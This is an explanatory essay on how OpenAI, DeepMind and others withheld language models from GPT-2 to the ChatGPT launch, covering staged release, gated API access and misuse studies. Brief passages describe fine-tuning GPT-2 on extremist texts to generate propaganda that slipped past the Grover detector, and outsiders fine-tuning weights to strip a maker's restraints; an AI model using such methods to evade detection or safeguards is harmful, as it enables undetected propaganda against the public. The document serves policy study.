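# How AI labs withheld models while ahead, from GPT-2 to the ChatGPT launch

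## What it means to withhold an AI model

Withholding an AI model means choosing not to release a finished model, or part of what outsiders need to use or rebuild it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all did this between February 2019 and November 2022. Each is a frontier lab, an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of its time, and each had models ahead of what the public could use. OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the other two opened chatbots less than four months later. Anthropic offered Claude to customers on 14 March 2023, after a few months of closed testing with partners such as Notion and Quora, according to its *Introducing Claude* (2023). A week later, Hsiao and Collins (2023) announced in *Try Bard and share your feedback* that people in the United States and Britain could sign up for Google's chatbot, Bard. Either Google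 and Anthropic did a great deal of work in those months, or some of their reasons for waiting no longer applied once a rival had launched.

### Models, training and release

A language model is a program that continues text. Hsiao and Collins, both vice-presidents at Google, compare it to a prediction engine that selects one word at a time from those likely to come next, with some variation so that the results are not too dull. A chatbot is a language model that its maker has adapted for conversation and made available on a page where people can type to it.

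A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units connected to each other. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In training, developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors, so nobody writes rules for which word should follow which. Anyone who has the finished weights, and computers large enough to run them, can use the model without its maker. Researchers also call the weights parameters and use their number as a rough measure of a model's size. The largest version of GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters.

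The first and costliest stage of training takes weeks or months and, for today's leading models, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Fine-tuning, which comes afterwards and costs far less, trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. *Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019) describes one method, in which developers freeze the network's early layers, which have learned general features of the data, and retrain only the last few for a new task. An outsider with the weights can also fine-tune the model, including to remove whatever restraints its maker trained in.

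Releasing a model is a separate decision from training it. A lab can run a finished model on its own computers for its own staff and give the public access later, or never. It can give outsiders access by letting them download the weights, or by keeping the weights and hosting the model itself. People usually use a hosted model through a web page. Other companies' software uses it through an API, a programming interface that sends requests to the model and returns its replies, so a firm can build a product on a model without having its weights.

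It can be hard to say when a model was "finished". The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to look for flaws in GPT-4. That was three months before it launched ChatGPT on an older model. The experts had early versions of GPT-4 and versions with safeguards still in development, and OpenAI was running its own adversarial tests of the launch version as late as 10 March 2023. It released GPT-4 that month, so the delay was about seven months if counted from August but almost nothing if counted from 10 March.

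### Four things a lab can keep back

A lab can withhold a model partly or completely. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. In a staged release, the lab publishes a family of models from smallest to largest, pausing between releases to study the effects. As a lab moves toward full openness, it gives others the model's weights, its code and data, use of the model, and knowledge about it.

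A lab that keeps a model's weights prevents outsiders from altering the model or running it where the lab cannot monitor it. The lab can also still decide later whether to release the weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that a developer who has shared a file cannot take it back or be sure that the recipients will not pass it on.

The code is the set of programs that ran the training, and the data is the text the model was trained on. With both and enough computing power, a competent outside group can train a comparable model, which is known as replication. Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and misuse among the reasons a lab may keep this material private.

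A lab can also allow or refuse use of a model while keeping everything else to itself. Shevlane treats a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Under gated access, a lab lets people use the tool but keeps the information, so it can choose its users, monitor their requests and shut out those who break the rules. Leaving pieces out of a download is a poor way to get the same control. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. The release did not work on its own, but users who found substitute code online had the complete model. Hosting a model can also expose information about it, though it reveals less. Solaiman notes that people could use testing software from the open research collective EleutherAI to work out the sizes of OpenAI's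 GPT-3 models through the API.

Finally, a lab can withhold knowledge of its method or of the model's existence. Only a select group inside the lab knows about the systems at the closed end of Solaiman's gradient, even after training is complete.

When a lab announced that it was "not releasing" a model, it often withheld only the weights and still published a paper on the model. This restrains other developers much less than silence does. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, the far larger successor to GPT-2, in May 2020 but kept the weights. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind, a lab owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Meta had completed a deliberate replication of GPT-3 and shared the weights after 23 months. DeepMind did not disclose Gopher for a year. The model card in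 *Scaling Language Models*, the paper that introduced Gopher in December 2021, dates the model to December 2020. During that year, outside groups could not copy Gopher's design, use its scores to argue for bigger budgets, or know that there was anything new to catch up with.

The seven months do not prove that OpenAI's paper led to Gopher, since DeepMind might have built it anyway. Meta's replication is firmer evidence, because a lab has to know about a model before it can set out to replicate it. Varshney and colleagues make the stronger general claim that learning something is possible often spurs later work more than a detailed account of how to do it. OpenAI conceded part of this about GPT-2 in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). It accepted that once it had described the model and released a small version, obscurity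 could no longer protect the larger versions from determined imitators.

Keeping a model fully closed also has drawbacks, because only the developer can study it. Outsiders cannot find its faults or prepare for its effects, and the few organisations rich enough to build such systems keep the power to decide what happens next. People who fear a race between labs will tend to prefer that developers publish nothing, while those who fear unaccountable companies will want a paper.

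### Who was ahead

A lab can be ahead of its rivals, meaning it has trained a more capable model than any of them, or ahead of the public, meaning it has a more capable model than people outside the lab can use. The two are easy to confuse. A lead over the public is much easier to show, because a paper with strong results and no accompanying product provides most of the evidence. Showing that a lab led its rivals requires knowing what the rivals had but had not disclosed. In mid-2021, for example, published work gave no reason to rank DeepMind above OpenAI in language models, but DeepMind had kept Gopher unpublished for half a year.

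The labs were often guessing as well. Before it announced GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other labs would publish something similar. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far attempts to replicate the model had got.

Labs choose which results to publish. They can cherry-pick sample outputs, and their test scores may not measure what a product needs. DeepMind's researchers tested Gopher mainly on how well it predicted text and much less on how well it wrote long passages, so a high score for predicting text is weak evidence that Gopher would have made a good chatbot.

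Outsiders still usually cannot see how the models a lab uses internally score on standard tests, how those models differ from the public ones, or what share of internal computing goes to them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) ask developers to report all three. They also acknowledge that labs have reasons to resist, because such figures could alert competitors to a new training run and push them to speed up their own work.

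### Six motives, and how to tell them apart

Labs seldom hold a model back for one reason. Shevlane describes OpenAI's decision to offer GPT-3 only through an API as partly commercial and partly a response to the danger of mass-produced disinformation. An API suits both purposes because it lets a lab block propagandists and charge customers. We therefore can't infer a lab's motive from the decision alone. We need evidence that we would expect to see under one motive but not under another.

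| Motive | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of misuse | The lab studies particular harms during the delay and ties release to what it finds | It admits anyone who pays, with no limits on use |
| Fear of starting a race | It keeps quiet about the model's abilities as well as the model | It advertises record scores while keeping the model back |
| Reputation | Internal records dwell on embarrassing outputs and bad press | It puts its own name on a product with the same known faults |
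| Protecting an existing business | The delay falls on products that would compete with what the company already sells | The company has no such business |
| Cost of serving users | It releases a smaller version, or caps use | The model is cheap to run and stays private anyway |
| Unfinished product | The released version differs a good deal from the withheld one | It launches much the same model soon after a rival does |

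Even after such tests, several motives can remain possible. When Google opened Bard, Hsiao and Collins said that it ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, Google's conversational model, and that Google was capping the number of exchanges in a dialogue. They also showed it getting a houseplant's scientific name wrong. The Decoder, a German AI news site, noted that Bard was free, carried no advertising, would be expensive to run if many people used it, and might eventually compete with Google Search, the company's main source of money. These facts are consistent with holding a model back to limit costs, to protect an existing business, or because the product is unfinished. They are weak evidence about why Google had waited in 2021, because they describe a launch in March 2023.

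The timing of a release is weak evidence of why a lab withheld its model. Suppose a lab holds its model until a rival launches something similar, then launches too. If it feared misuse, it can reason that one more chatbot adds little harm. If it feared starting a race, the race has already started. If it was protecting its business, waiting longer now puts that business at risk. Each motive would lead the lab to release at the same time. Documents from before ChatGPT's launch are therefore better evidence than explanations that founders and executives gave years afterwards, when they knew how things had turned out and had a stake in how people remembered them.

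Another test of a lab's sincerity is what it gave up in customers, revenue or standing by withholding a model. A 2023 brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined costly signals, which are statements or actions that will bring the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to follow through. Senders can bind themselves by public commitment, or they can spend money at the outset, in instalments later, or at the outset with a chance of earning it back. The reasoning behind all four is that a sender without the professed intention would not accept the loss. A lab gave up very little if it could not have sold the model anyway, but it may have given up a great deal if it was ahead. Judging its sincerity therefore depends on establishing who was ahead, which is uncertain.

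### Five questions for every case

Each case of withholding raises five questions: what the lab withheld, from whom, for how long, why, and what it did with the time. The second question needs as much care as the first, because a lab can keep a model from the public while sharing it with chosen partners and having its own staff use it daily.

For a year, DeepMind withheld everything about Gopher, including the news that the model existed. In December 2021 it published the method and results but kept the weights, the training text and the software that had prepared the text from everyone outside the company. In the model card, DeepMind named its own researchers as the intended users and ruled out public access, with no end date. It also warned against building applications on Gopher without further work on safety and fairness. Its researchers had found that the model could produce toxic language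 and that it repeated stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. These concerns are a reason for keeping the weights, but they don't explain a year without a paper. Some of the year presumably went on testing, which covered a long list of language tasks as well as bias by gender, race, religion and country, though nothing in the results shows that the tests needed all twelve months.

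## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had handled GPT-2 in nearly the opposite way to how DeepMind handled Gopher. On 14 February 2019 it announced the model, published its test scores and samples of its writing, and explained why it was not releasing the model to the public. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), is the best evidence of what the lab thought at the time, because it was written before anyone knew how the episode would turn out.

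OpenAI trained the full 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To keep the quality up, it used only pages whose links had received at least three points from users of the discussion site Reddit. GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of GPT, a model OpenAI had published some months earlier. It had more than ten times as many parameters and was trained on more than ten times as much data.

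The larger model could do much more than earlier ones. It could continue a prompt for a page or more and stay roughly on the subject. It also beat the best published scores on several tests of predicting text without training for them, which researchers call a zero-shot result. In one of these tests, LAMBADA, a model must guess the next word in a passage, which requires following the passage at some length. The usual score is perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is still choosing between at each step, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 8.6 on LAMBADA, where the previous record was 99 and people score between 1 and 2.

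GPT-2 repeated itself, changed subject without warning and sometimes described fires burning under water. About half of its samples were reasonable on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit, but it did worse on technical subjects. It was far worse than specialised systems at translating, summarising and answering questions.

### The decision of 14 February

OpenAI released a much smaller version of GPT-2, code for generating text with it, and a technical paper. It withheld the full model's weights, the training text and the training code. A few journalists had access to the full model before the announcement but academics did not, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained about this.

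OpenAI named four misuses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (deceptive messages meant to extract passwords or money). People already did all of these by hand, but OpenAI worried that a text generator would make them cheap enough to do on a far larger scale.

OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model and publish their own version. It argued that withholding the model would limit which organisations did so first and give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI was not sure the decision was right and described it as an experiment. It thought the underlying techniques were too central to AI research for anyone to control them without slowing the whole field, which may be why it published the paper. It promised to discuss the strategy again in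 six months.

OpenAI also hoped that other labs would use GPT-2 to work out how to decide what to publish. In its 2018 charter, it had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less over time, and it now described GPT-2 as a possible early case.

### "Too dangerous to release"

The phrase people remember, "too dangerous to release", came from the press. On 15 February, Cockburn (2019) reported in the Independent, in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, that OpenAI considered the software too dangerous to make public. The words do not appear in OpenAI's announcement or in its follow-up posts in May, August and November. The Next Web, in *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, blamed the headlines for the public's impression but considered most of the reporting itself quite deep.

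The headline "too dangerous to release" was a natural shortening of OpenAI's statement that it was withholding the model because of possible malicious uses, but it left out OpenAI's uncertainty. OpenAI had published a list of things that might go wrong, told readers that it might be mistaken, and conceded that others could build the same thing. A reader of the headline would suppose instead that OpenAI had tested the model and found it dangerous.

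### From withholding to staged release

When OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019, it did not promise to release a larger one. EFF objected that month that the lab had given no date or plan for a final release. OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in a May update to its original post, when it released the second-smallest of the four versions. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) also dates the lab's change of stance to May.

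By November, OpenAI was describing the release as more planned than it had appeared in February. Solaiman and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, described staged release as the process the lab had chosen, with February as its first step, and the post accompanying the last model referred to an "original staged release plan". OpenAI may have had such a plan in private from the beginning, but it had publicly announced only that it was not releasing the trained model. The difference matters because a staged release assumes that the largest model will come out eventually unless something goes wrong.

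| Month in 2019 | Version released | Size first given | Released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 117 million | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Samples of text from all four versions, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | Six-month report and a template agreement for sharing models |
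| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model to the public nearly nine months after announcing it. Some articles from spring 2019 give older parameter counts, which OpenAI had corrected by August.

OpenAI justified each step separately. In May it reasoned that many groups could already train something as good as the 355-million-parameter model. It also considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much human help that took, and how much demand there was for harmless uses. In August OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change that plan. It did not say how bad the finding or the misuse would have to be.

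From May, OpenAI let selected researchers study versions of GPT-2 that it had not released to the public. It made agreements with Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Under the template that Solaiman and colleagues published, a partner could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it on or use it commercially. The partner had to report on its work every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds, but this still gave it some control over the evidence about its own decision. The agreements took a lot of negotiating, and OpenAI concluded that there was no standard way to share a model.

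### What nine months of study found

#### Could readers tell?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. In their early work, a person generated samples and picked out good ones, as the staff of a disinformation operation might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged such articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had results by model size. Readers found hand-picked samples from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time. The rate for the larger versions was statistically indistinguishable from that for the real article.

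Hand-picking makes a model look better than it is, because readers see only the best three or four of every twenty attempts, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without hand-picking. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar debris. For each version, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

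The averages were 6.07 for the 355 million version, 6.72 for the 774 million version and 6.91 for the full model. The gap between the two largest was not statistically significant, though the full model's best stories did somewhat better. Some readers called their story fake news, but none of them said a machine had written it. Others noticed errors and explained them away. One reader did catch a story's false claim that the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars.

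These results are useful, but the evidence behind them is narrow. All the stories came from one sentence about one event, and the researchers surveyed readers of each version in turn, so the news could have affected one group more than another.

In its final release post, OpenAI wrote that it was more inclined to release the full model because it was only slightly more credible than the version already public. That reasoning is sound for the last step but weaker as a defence of the whole sequence, because a lab that compares each model only with the one before can end up releasing a much more credible model through a series of small increases. The significant gain had come between the 355 million and 774 million parameter versions. OpenAI released the 774 million version in August, and wrote in the same post that research on how convincing synthetic text was had made it more cautious.

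#### Could extremists use it?

Researchers at Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tried to make GPT-2 produce propaganda. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of four sets of texts: manifestos by white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist writings, and Marxist-Leninist works from Lenin to Peru's Shining Path. They then used each copy to generate about 50 passages, starting from a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. To check whether the output matched the ideology, they looked at the output's most distinctive words and used an algorithm to sort the passages by topic.

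Most of the passages matched the views in their sources. Exceptions included an attack on Christianity from the copy fine-tuned on white supremacist texts, which the researchers traced to a manifesto that had set out its opponents' arguments in order to rebut them. They also ran the output through the detector built for Grover, a news-writing model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The detector caught a much smaller share of machine text after fine-tuning. But it almost never flagged human writing, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network would be grounds for suspicion.

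This study was the most direct evidence of danger from the nine-month staged release, and OpenAI released the full model anyway. The decision was easier to defend because the study did not compare model sizes. It showed that people could use GPT-2 for extremist purposes, but not that the full model would be worse than the smaller versions they could already download.

#### Could software catch it?

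OpenAI's work on detecting GPT-2's text went less well than it had hoped. In May it published a simple detector that distinguished the model's unrestricted output from human text 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. By November it had a detector built on RoBERTa, a language model of a different design, that detected the largest version's text about 95% of the time. But a detector trained on text generated with one setting could do little better than guess on text generated with another, although training on varied text helped. Short passages were also harder to classify.

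In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.99% of the time. If a social network checked a million posts written by people, and the detector was equally accurate on human and machine text, it would wrongly flag 50,000 posts at 95% accuracy, 1,000 at 99.9% and 100 at 99.99%. OpenAI accepted that its detector was not good enough to use alone, and recommended combining it with human judgement and information about the accounts posting the text.

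OpenAI treated detection's failure to reach the necessary standard as a reason for release, saying it published the full model's code and weights to make detection easier. Grover's developers had earlier argued that publishing large generators would help people defend against them, and Solaiman and colleagues had replied that publication also enables misuse and that the defences can fail. Both points are valid, but by November OpenAI had in effect decided that the first outweighed the second for this model.

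#### Was anyone misusing it?

OpenAI also watched public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, mostly for spam and phishing, and a small number who announced plans, but no sign that they had written the software to do it. Most of them seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the talk had died down by the middle of May. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the model's dangers had prompted the discussion.

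The monitoring is good evidence about amateurs, but it is poor evidence about governments because state agencies do not plan their operations on open forums. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not follow such groups, although it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The public also had only the smaller versions for most of the period, so an absence of misuse in those months is weak evidence of what people would do with the full model.

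OpenAI's later experience suggests that it had been looking for the wrong kind of misuse. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected, or had not expected to be common. Examples included promotions for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. Disinformation campaigns, the main fear in 2019, had not been the dominant form of misuse.

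Of the four lines of evidence, the credibility scores and the monitoring favoured release, while the extremism study and the detection results gave reasons for caution. Two other considerations probably mattered as much as any of these. Other groups had replicated GPT-2 or published larger models by November, so withholding the model would have protected little. OpenAI also wanted to complete the staged release so that other developers could learn from the whole process.

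### The argument over withholding

Many academic specialists in language were unimpressed from the first day. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised their complaint that the model was only a bigger version of an old one and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate publicity. Jeremy Howard, who had helped to develop some of the methods behind such models, agreed that the technique was not a leap forward. But he thought his colleagues had missed the point, because showing that something can be done is often the most important step in developing a technology, and every layperson he had spoken to was astonished.

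The suspicion of hype had some basis. OpenAI had briefed journalists before academics, admitted to choosing its published samples by hand, and ended its post by advertising jobs. EFF thought OpenAI should have offered a risk assessment instead of a bullet-point list. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the model was as alarming as the coverage suggested.

Yet OpenAI's behavior fits a real concern about misuse. A publicity stunt would not have required nine months of partner studies, and a lab interested only in attention would have had little reason to publish results as awkward as Middlebury's. The behavior doesn't fit a fear of starting a race, because OpenAI advertised record scores and explained how it had achieved them. The publicity and the caution could easily have served the same end, since OpenAI needed an audience if it wanted to set an example to other labs.

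A more substantial dispute concerned whether text generators were dangerous in the way OpenAI feared. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. Governments have to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about them does not protect anyone from fallout, whereas knowing about Photoshop does protect people from doctored photographs. Zhang expected that synthetic text would likewise fool people less the more widely they could use it. He also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to do harm. In OpenAI's showpiece, a story about unicorns that spoke English, the animals had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He had to soften part of this argument because he had been looking at the wrong page of unselected samples, and the right ones were much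 closer to the showpieces.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine, The Gradient, with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He argued that people cannot discount text as they do suspicious pictures, because they communicate through written and spoken language and use photographs mostly to support what they say. He was less worried about long fake articles than about astroturfing, or faking popular support. Someone had flooded the US communications regulator with comments against net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, but the comments were recognizable as fakes because their wording was almost identical. GPT-2 could word every comment differently, and it would be less likely to contradict itself in two sentences than in a long article.

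Zelikman makes the stronger argument in this exchange about the nature of the harm, and OpenAI's later experience partly supports him. Its work on GPT-3 led it to think that short posts amplifying misleading material might be a greater risk than long articles. But Zelikman also conceded that he expected a copy of the model to appear within months, and that the governments and large companies with the most to gain from it could pay for their own. Both points weaken the case for withholding the model.

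Howard had the same difficulty. He guessed that withholding the model would gain at least a couple of months, and he valued that time because in computer security, people who find a flaw are supposed to warn others before publishing the details. But he thought the gravest threat was a foreign power willing to spend about $100,000 to build its own copy. In his view, withholding would not stop that, and it would leave ordinary people without the means to study the technology or defend against it. He thought both outcomes were bad and did not claim to know which was worse.

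EFF rejected the analogy with computer security altogether. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term for keeping a software flaw quiet until its maker has repaired it. With synthetic text, there is no maker to notify and no repair to wait for. Society has to adapt, and it adapts more slowly if it cannot see the technology. The objection is strong against the February decision, which named no end date, but weaker against the later stages, when OpenAI could point to studies under way. Even then, OpenAI never followed Zhang's suggestion to commit to a release date.

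Withholding GPT-2 also held back research. EFF noted that Google had fully published its language model BERT less than six months earlier, and that BERT had already led to a great deal of new work. If a respected lab stopped sharing, companies with commercial reasons for secrecy would find it easier to do the same. Vanya Cohen, who had built an open copy of GPT-2 after a master's degree at Brown University, told MIT Technology Review that withholding slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognising their own output.

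OpenAI's detection results only partly support Cohen's argument. A detector built on RoBERTa, which does not generate text, consistently beat one of the same capacity built on GPT-2. Training such a detector requires plenty of text from the large model, but OpenAI had been publishing that text since May. Without the weights, however, outsiders could not fine-tune the full model and test whether their detectors still worked. Middlebury had used fine-tuning to get past Grover's detector.

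The defence that lasted best was that withholding GPT-2 would set a precedent for more dangerous models, however small the risks of GPT-2 itself. Zelikman called it a good toy example because researchers could argue about withholding a model with limited consequences and have rules ready for one with serious consequences. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that people building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, would need many past cases to learn from, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. Some sceptics partly agreed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip maker Nvidia, thought a staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy but saw value in the precedent. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual process but questioned the fanfare.

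### The labs that followed

For a few months, some other developers followed OpenAI's precedent. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover when they announced it in May 2019, gave some researchers early access and studied how attackers might use it. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, published a conversational system that month but kept some of its internal models private. The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345 million parameter version of its text generator, HAIM, and justified the size by pointing to what OpenAI and Grover's developers had already made public. Other developers were treating OpenAI's latest release as a rough upper limit for their own. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich who had replicated GPT-2, decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers.

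All of this depended on goodwill, and OpenAI looked for a more durable arrangement. In March 2019 it held a discussion of publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a group of AI companies and other organisations that included OpenAI. The two began a joint project in June. Salesforce, a software company, tried an early version of the process when it decided to publish CTRL, its own large language model.

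Partnership on AI's project web page, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, described several ways a lab could delay publication. It could wait until safeguards were ready, release in stages, fix a date in advance, or wait for an outside event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. The Partnership also warned that a competitor might use one lab's delay to launch first, and that a company might cite responsibility when its real aim was to protect its intellectual property.

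Partnership on AI published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* on 6 May 2021, more than two years after GPT-2's announcement. The paper made six recommendations. It asked researchers to report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power it used, and to make discussion of consequences normal. It asked research leaders to review consequences earlier and commend people who identify harmful ones. It also asked conferences and journals to consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

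None of the six recommendations covered when a lab should withhold a model or for how long. They were a reasonable start as norms for authors and conferences, but they gave no guidance to a company with a finished model and customers waiting. The Partnership on AI had found that researchers disagreed about whether the consequences of their work were their responsibility, and those who thought so disagreed about what to do. The paper listed as future work common rules for deploying products and a way to grade research by risk. By October 2021 the Partnership was recommending the paper to the US government in its advice on a national AI research resource (Partnership on AI, 2021).

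### The quarrel over what GPT-2 meant

Years later, OpenAI and one of the people behind the decision gave different reasons for it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* said that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump. It had therefore thought a lab could practise for that moment only by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had treated GPT-2. The company now expected gradual progress, in which releasing each system teaches a lab how to make the next one safe.

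Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and had since left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Fortune). He said that none of the caution had rested on a belief in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, just as the company now recommended. He feared that OpenAI's new account of the release would put the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution, and that the company would keep releasing models unless someone could show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

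OpenAI was defending a policy of frequent releases, and Brundage was defending a decision he had helped make and explain. The documents from 2019 support Brundage on the main point. The February announcement gives near-term misuse as the reason for withholding and does not mention a sudden arrival of general intelligence. But OpenAI's idea of practice also dates from 2019, as Clark offered much the same reason that August. Brundage's description of a step-by-step release is accurate only from May onwards, because in February OpenAI had published one small model and had not committed to releasing a second.

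## GPT-3 and access through a paid interface, 2020 to 2021

In May 2020, six months after releasing the full GPT-2, OpenAI announced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 and ten times as many as any earlier language model of the same general design. OpenAI never published the weights. Its GitHub repository, *GPT-3* (2020), held samples of the model's writing and statistics about its training text. From June, selected users could send text to GPT-3 through an API and receive a continuation.

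GPT-3 suited this arrangement better than GPT-2 would have because a business could get useful work from it without having a copy of the model. Developers usually had to fine-tune earlier models to get good results, but GPT-3 could often learn a task from examples in the prompt, such as a few English sentences with their French translations. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, which was the best score of any model that had to answer without looking things up.

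GPT-3's abilities were uneven. It struggled to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Brown and colleagues wrote only that it sometimes rivalled the best fine-tuned systems and occasionally beat them. OpenAI (2024) later made a stronger claim in a comment to a US government agency, describing GPT-3 as much more capable than any earlier language model on every benchmark.

### Why OpenAI chose an API

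OpenAI (2020) announced the API on 11 June and gave three reasons for not publishing the models instead. First, sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, it argued that the models were so expensive to run that only large companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller ones could use an API. Third, it could not predict what people would do with the models, so it thought it safer to widen access gradually than to publish models it could not withdraw.

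The argument about cost is plausible. The expense presumably came from the hardware needed to hold so large a model and the expertise needed to run it. Electricity added little, since Brown and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages with GPT-3 took about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents' worth.

OpenAI had little direct evidence of harm from misuse. Brown and colleagues had monitored forums where people discuss disinformation and computer fraud, and since the spring of 2019 they had found fewer experiments with language models and no successful use of one. Professional threat analysts had seen no change in the operations of state-backed groups either. But the trend in the models' abilities worried the researchers. People had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones, and a more reliable model would be more useful to propagandists, because a bot that writes nonsense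 even 1% of the time needs a person to check its posts.

OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 model a few months earlier, and recalled in 2024 that seeing no significant misuse had given it the confidence to do so. It saw no successful misuse of GPT-3 either, but it withheld the weights and set no date or condition for releasing them. GPT-3 was more capable, which is a fair reason for more caution, but it was also OpenAI's first commercial product.

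### How gated access worked

People applied through a form about their background and why they wanted access, according to Educative's developer course *Accessing the OpenAI API*. OpenAI admitted them in batches and monitored what they did. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the first version was a free two-month private test. By September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications. A separate programme for academics also drew tens of thousands of applicants, but OpenAI initially admitted very few and gave priority to research on fairness and representation.

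OpenAI worked out many of the controls after launching the interface. In July, OpenAI (2020) was relying on individual vetting of users and on its power to end access for harassment, deception, radicalisation, spam or faked popular support. By 18 September it also required a review of every application before launch. Packt's *Going live*, a chapter of a developers' handbook, explains that an application counted as launched if it served more than five people, even if they were all colleagues. A developer who skipped the review could lose access at once, without warning and perhaps permanently.

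On the review form, OpenAI asked developers who their users would be, how much text those users could enter and receive, and what the developers would do about misuse. It also wanted a short video of the application at work, including the application's response to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI usually replied within two working days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal. That is fast for a safety review, which suggests that reviewers mostly checked whether an application fitted a known category.

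Reviewers cared most about how open-ended an application was. A tool that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject was much easier to abuse than one that answered questions on a single topic. Developers could make a risky product more acceptable by restricting who could use it, limiting the length of its output, filtering that output or having a person check it. OpenAI ruled out some products altogether, including generators of tweets and Instagram posts. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, a developer called Harish learned that an application did not have to name GPT-3 but must not lead users to think a human was replying.

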